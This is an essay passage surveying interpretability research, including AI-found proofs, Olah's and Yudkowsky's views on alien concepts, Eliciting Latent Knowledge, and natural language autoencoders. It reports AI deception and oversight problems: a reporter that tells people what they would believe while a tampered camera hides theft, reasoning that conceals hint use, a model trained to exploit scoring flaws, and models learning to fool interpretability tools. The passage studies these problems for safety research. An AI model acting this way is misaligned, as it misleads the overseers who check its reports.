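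More importantly, these experiments tested only models, so they don't show whether a person who learns one of the words predicts the model's behaviour better. The researchers had also chosen most of the behaviours, so the model was mostly learning human concepts. The main exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when it had the word and 28% when it had only five examples. So one model can learn which answers another rates as more probable, but that doesn't help people learn the concept.

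*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a language model as a tutor. The tutor would find out what a chess player already understands, introduce one of AlphaZero's concepts under an invented name, and set puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability. This would probably work better than showing everyone the same four examples, but it is only an idea so far.

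### Proofs that machines found

Mathematics should be the easiest field for people to learn from machines. Minsky expected all minds to share arithmetic, and a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems, which tested how easily people could learn mathematics from machines.

One success involves the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins a collection of points. Since 1995, computer scientists had known a method whose expected running time grows in proportion to the number of available links, but it depends on random choices. The best guarantee without randomness was very slightly worse. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that achieves proportional growth without random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated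 by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

You can't simplify an argument well without understanding it, so here people seem to have learned what the machine had found. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on a related problem, describes a similar division of labour, in which researchers developed the ideas in discussion with a model and checked the results themselves.

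The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a much harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. But in *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

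Buzzard wasn't doubting the proof. Checking a proof, understanding it and understanding how someone found it are different achievements, as a much simpler theorem shows. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can check a proof of this line by line. You can see *why* it is true by picturing a square of dots. Adding an L-shaped border of 7 dots turns a 3-by-3 square into a 4-by-4 one, and each border after that needs two more dots than the last. You can understand this and still may not know how anyone thought of drawing borders.

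People have checked the argument for the spanning-tree algorithm and apparently understood it, but that doesn't show how the model came up with the ideas. For the Riemann hypothesis, they have so far only checked the argument. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) compares mathematicians to astronomers who used to be their own telescopes and now have a separate instrument. Mathematicians can trust a proof without knowing how the AI works because they can check the proof directly, whereas interpretability researchers want to explain what goes on inside the AI.

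The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs should be intelligible and easy to share, so that mathematicians can see for themselves that a result is true instead of trusting someone else. They admit that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians routinely rely on one another. Machine checking is arguably better at ruling out errors, but it doesn't provide the ideas, which mathematicians could have used on other problems. A paper can offer both the ideas and a machine check. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another recent work on algorithms, comes as an ordinary paper with Lean files for its main results.

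The Riemann proof doesn't show that Claude used concepts beyond human grasp, either. People designed Lean, and anyone who knows the language can follow each step, but there are too many steps. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke and put the length at about 60,000. Reading that many at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years. Alpöge also said that he had let the proof grow because he couldn't make it readable anyway, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

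A much shorter version may therefore exist. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his profession to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If mathematicians find such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a few years, that will strongly support explanatory optimism. They have had only two weeks, so it is too early to count their failure so far as evidence against it.

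### Unfamiliar, too large or unlearnable

There are three different reasons why someone might not understand a machine's concept, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The concept may just be unfamiliar. Researchers have observed this several times, in AlphaZero's plans and in the odd meaning of "lack". People made progress in these cases once they had examples or an explanation, though the grandmasters still missed about half of the puzzles.

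Or it may be **too large** for a person to hold in mind, as the Riemann proof is in its present form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A long proof may have a shorter version, just as the picture of the square replaces any number of additions, but a list of a million random door codes has none. Each entry is simple and the list is useful, but there is nothing further to understand. If a network's knowledge is partly like this, people can look things up in that part but never summarise it. Nobody knows how much of a large network's knowledge is of this kind.

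Size alone doesn't contradict explanatory optimism, because the principle allows people unlimited time and paper. An explanation that takes 16 years to read therefore satisfies the principle, but it is of little use to someone who has to decide this week whether to trust a machine.

Finally, a concept may be **unlearnable in principle**, as relativity is for Nagel's imaginary people who never develop beyond the age of nine. Nobody has observed such a concept in a machine, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure they had. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nine years later, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that people had yet to understand the general concept behind the move. That concept might be beyond people, or they might have lacked the right examples, enough time or a good teacher. Yates (2026), in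 *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that mathematics may just have had its own move 37.

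## What limits does this set for interpretability?

Concepts like the one behind move 37 are a minor problem for interpretability if they stay rare, but a serious one if they become more common as machines improve. Researchers have predicted both outcomes, and a few have begun to measure which is happening.

### Clearer, then stranger

Before *Zoom In* came out, its first author, Chris Olah, conjectured that interpretability would fall, rise and then fall again as models improve, as Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The simplest models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones. With more capacity the concepts become crisp, and around human level they are much like ours. Beyond that level, Olah expected them to stay crisp but become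 increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability was that stronger image networks seemed to have clearer concepts. For example, InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. He only speculated about the later fall. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he suggested that AlphaGo must have concepts that human players lack, but hoped that people could learn them with effort. On this view, alien concepts are very useful once learned, but learning them takes more work as models improve.

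Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found the evidence weak because nobody knew how the networks built these apparently human concepts. He also pointed out that even a concept that is easy to understand can be hard to find. People understand each other's concepts well enough, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain.

### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky part

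Yudkowsky doesn't expect machine concepts to be clear at any stage. He wrote that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably wouldn't translate well into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers. Wentworth quotes this passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where he looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions.

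Wentworth thinks the limits depend on the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it fails badly, a faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's terms might be too long to fit in the machine. Interpretability would then find only rough correlations that break down in new situations, and better tools wouldn't fix this. If the hypothesis mostly holds, most human concepts have reasonably short translations, even in a very capable AI. Wentworth expects it to mostly hold, but gives a probability of about 10–20% to Yudkowsky's view that it fails badly.

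Yudkowsky's reply is milder than the passage about GPT-3. He expects some match between human and machine concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in a machine. He expects less of a match for concepts to do with actions, and least for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky counts human values as heavily reflective. He guesses that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether developers can reliably point a system at any goal. Wentworth doubts that they do, since he doesn't expect today's training methods to achieve that either.

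Both expect electrons to be easier than values, but it is unclear how many concepts are like electrons. Even familiar concepts are hard to classify. One participant in the discussion listed "marriage" as a concept that isn't reflective. Another replied that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had.

Another participant argued that any system that predicts people well, whatever its own goals, will need a model of human values. That seems right, and it would give researchers a model to look for. But a machine could have an excellent concept of what people find easy without ever using it in its own work.

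### Are better models easier to interpret?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this for vision models with 377 people. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six models, and showed each participant pictures that strongly activated a feature. Participants either clicked on the part of a new picture where the feature should be active or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, features from an older model trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Features from four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80, although these models were better at classifying pictures.

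The researchers conclude that capability doesn't predict interpretability, but they tested only six models, so they could have detected only a very strong relationship. The correlation between clicking scores and classification accuracy was −0.48, which could be chance or a real decline. Five of the models were also the same size, so the study compares ways of training more than it tests the effect of scale.

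Models that agreed with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to have more interpretable features (the correlation was 0.84). Agreement about fine distinctions made no clear difference. This is good news if machines and people converge only coarsely, because coarse agreement may be the kind that helps people most. However, the result comes from only six models, and the researchers had tried several possible predictors.

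People judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task.

For language models, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored how well short descriptions of 100 neurons distinguished text that activated them from text that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Among ordinary models, the narrowest scored 0.565, a wider one 0.605 and the widest 0.667. Scores rose with width, as Olah would predict, but only slightly. Allowing only a few neurons to be active at once made a much larger difference than width did. A model with this limit, as wide as the widest ordinary one, scored 0.866.

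*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that most individual connections between neurons had no reliable interpretation, even in models built to be readable. In two models with most connections removed, about 15% and 10% of the remaining ones had an interpretation that held up on new text. The figure was about 1% in a comparable ordinary model.

Developers can also build human concepts into the training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled text with over 33,000 concepts and trained models to pass much of their computation through them. The work comes from Guide Labs, which develops such models. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. The company's main model, with 8 billion parameters, came within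 about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Interpretability improved with scale in these models, but their training required human concepts, so we can't infer from this result what an ordinary model would do.

The largest ordinary models may also be harder to interpret. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) argues that they have more ways to combine their parts, may pack more features into the same neurons, and may spread the cause of each output over more components, but the survey includes no measurements. None of the language-model results comes from a system that clearly exceeds people, so Olah's second fall in interpretability is still a conjecture.

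### The diamond in the vault

Even if a machine's concepts are clear, people still need a way to find out what it represents with them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why the obvious method, training the machine to answer questions, might go wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's current view and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. The predictor could hardly get this video right without representing the tampering somewhere, but nobody could detect the tampering from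 the video.

Suppose the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in English. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. They want a **direct translator**, which puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. But they might get a **human simulator**, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

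| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable answers only for the first two rows, where both reporters are always right, so training on those rows does not favor either reporter. If the developers include the third row and the tampering fools them, they will mark the simulator's wrong answer as correct and train the reporter to give it.

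Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. One person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Those answers would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the reporter could learn to simulate those better-informed people too. It would then give wrong answers only when a thief used a trick that even they didn't understand, and nobody could supply the right answers for those cases.

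The reporters do differ when two situations look identical on camera, because the simulator has to give the same answer to both while the translator can distinguish them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* therefore considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but a bad reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Still, the probes for truth had much the same problem on a small scale, because they might have detected what experts widely believe instead of truth.

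### How a shared ontology would help

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories a system uses to describe the world. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault or in the robber's bag, while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. The translation is then fairly simple, because the reporter can find the points where there is diamond and check whether they lie inside the vault. If the predictor describes everything in terms of atoms or quantum fields, the translation takes more steps.

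The length of the translation matters because developers can train the reporter to be simple. A simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator only needs to connect each human concept to the predictor's states. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million numbers to specify, and the reporter has to handle 1,000 concepts. If each concept takes 100 numbers to translate, the translator needs 100,000 and is simpler. If each takes 10,000, the translator needs 10 million, and training for simplicity will favour the simulator. So if Wentworth is right that human concepts have short translations, it should be easier to train an honest reporter.

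But a shared ontology doesn't solve the problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the person's and the predictor's models reflect the same reality and that a way to translate between them exists. A search for that translation may still find the human simulator instead, because the simulator also fits everything people can check. The translator and the simulator can mean the same thing by "diamond" and differ only in whether they report the predictor's view of it or the person's.

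The preference for simplicity may also help less with language models. A model trained on human text already contains much information about what people would say, so a reporter that can reuse it doesn't have to specify a million new numbers to simulate a person.

A good test of the reporter would be to locate the part of the predictor's state that represents tampering, change it while keeping the predicted video the same, and see whether the reporter's answer changes. But anyone who could do this reliably would already have much of the information they wanted from the reporter.

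Christiano and colleagues worry most about concepts that don't fit neatly above or below ours in the way that atoms fit below diamonds. They think language models may do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and that this could get worse as models pass human abilities. The models would still write fluent English, but it would become less clear whether they were reporting their own information or predicting what a person would say.

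### Written reasoning

A language model that reasons in text may still need a reporter. Anyone can read the text, but it may only imitate what a person would write, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. *TRACE* (2026) reviews some of the evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that written reasoning can misreport what drives an answer, and Lanham and colleagues found that answers can stay the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupt it. Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models that exploited a hint mentioned it less than half the time.

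The text is readable because the models learned to write from people. Further training often rewards correct answers regardless of the text that leads to them, so that reward doesn't keep the reasoning readable. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with this kind of reward alone, and reported that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For its next model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Readability can therefore decline without anyone intending it, but developers can protect it if they are willing to accept some loss of performance.

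It is harder to say whether the reasoning of newer models has become less readable, partly because researchers measure different things. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that some ask an AI judge whether a person could follow the text, while others ask people. The paper adds that a passage can make sense at each step and still leave out something that only a stronger model could fill in. An AI judge strong enough to fill that gap might rate the passage as readable.

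### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also train a model to describe another model's activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this for three of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model receives an activation vector and writes a short description of it. A second copy reconstructs the vector from the description alone. The training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is accurate.

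Nothing in this reward requires the description to be true or even readable. To start the process off in ordinary English, the researchers first trained the describer to imitate summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each vector. They then penalised it for moving too far from that style. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt vectors}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean vector}},$$

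which reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another test, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme to fit about half the time.

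But many of the details are wrong. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, when Anthropic's describer made claims about the text Opus 4.6 was reading, it was right 64% of the time about broad themes, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details such as quotations. For instance, it named a chronicle that was never mentioned in a text about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. They advise reading the descriptions for themes that recur over several words.

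These figures cover only claims that people can check against the text. The describer exists to make claims about the model's own thinking, which are harder to check. For example, descriptions of the model suspecting a test were more common when it was taking one, and less common when the researchers made the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the model's internal state might just as well represent how artificial the prompt looks, which would change in the same way.

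Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a description can identify a vector without describing it correctly. Suppose the describer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats. The second copy would learn the swap and rebuild every vector perfectly, but a human reader would misidentify the animal every time.

*how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes close to this. One describer for a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, started training from ordinary summaries, and another started from deliberately false ones. After training, an AI judge counted 99.3% of the second describer's claims as false, but the vectors rebuilt from its descriptions explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the first. The first describer's share of true claims also fell, from 21% to 7.6%, as it learned to help rebuild the vectors. The false descriptions probably worked this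 well partly because they usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A describer trained on only the last part of each summary, which deals with that word, reached 0.67.

This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't make a description true. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's describers, which were much more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording their descriptions, or translating them into French, made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. On average, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones.

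A model may be better at describing its own activations than another model's, but this needn't mean that it can introspect. A simpler explanation, from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), is that a model already works in its own representation space, while any other model first has to learn to translate from it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports training models to describe their own internal procedures, but says that researchers must still verify the descriptions by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

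### Which aims survive coarse convergence

Hubinger's post lists four things Olah hoped to do with interpretability: check finished models for problems, design models deliberately, correct a model's reasoning during training, and learn about the world by looking inside models. These goals require very different amounts of agreement between human and machine concepts.

Looking for problems depends least on shared concepts. For the Russian answers, a broad theme was enough to suggest where to look, and the researchers found confirmation in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested AI agents on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes. Agents with access to the descriptions could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data. Researchers can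 do this kind of work even if no two models share their finer concepts, although they may have to repeat much of it for each new model.

Showing that a model has *no* serious problem is much harder. Researchers can't reliably distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans" using a description that is right about themes but usually wrong about details. They would also need to describe nearly everything the model does. Olah hoped to turn a network into code that people could read, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel. The 1% figure for connections in an ordinary model suggests this is a long way off. Several different explanations might also fit the same network.

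Deliberately designing a model to be interpretable depends least on convergence, because developers can require the model to use the concepts they want, as Guide Labs does. But this works only for concepts that people can already name, and some of the model's computation won't correspond to any of them.

Correcting a model's reasoning during training requires a translation that stays accurate even though the training tends to make it less accurate. Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained this way might learn only to look right in the researchers' tools. A coarse translation makes this easier, because many different computations would look the same.

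Learning about the world from a model's internals, which Olah's group called "microscope AI", is the most demanding use of interpretability. The most valuable concepts to find would be the ones people don't have yet, and agreement between humans and models about broad categories does nothing to reveal them. When Filan reviewed the idea, Go players had learned a good deal by watching strong programs play, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one. The study of grandmasters and AlphaZero has since gone further in chess.
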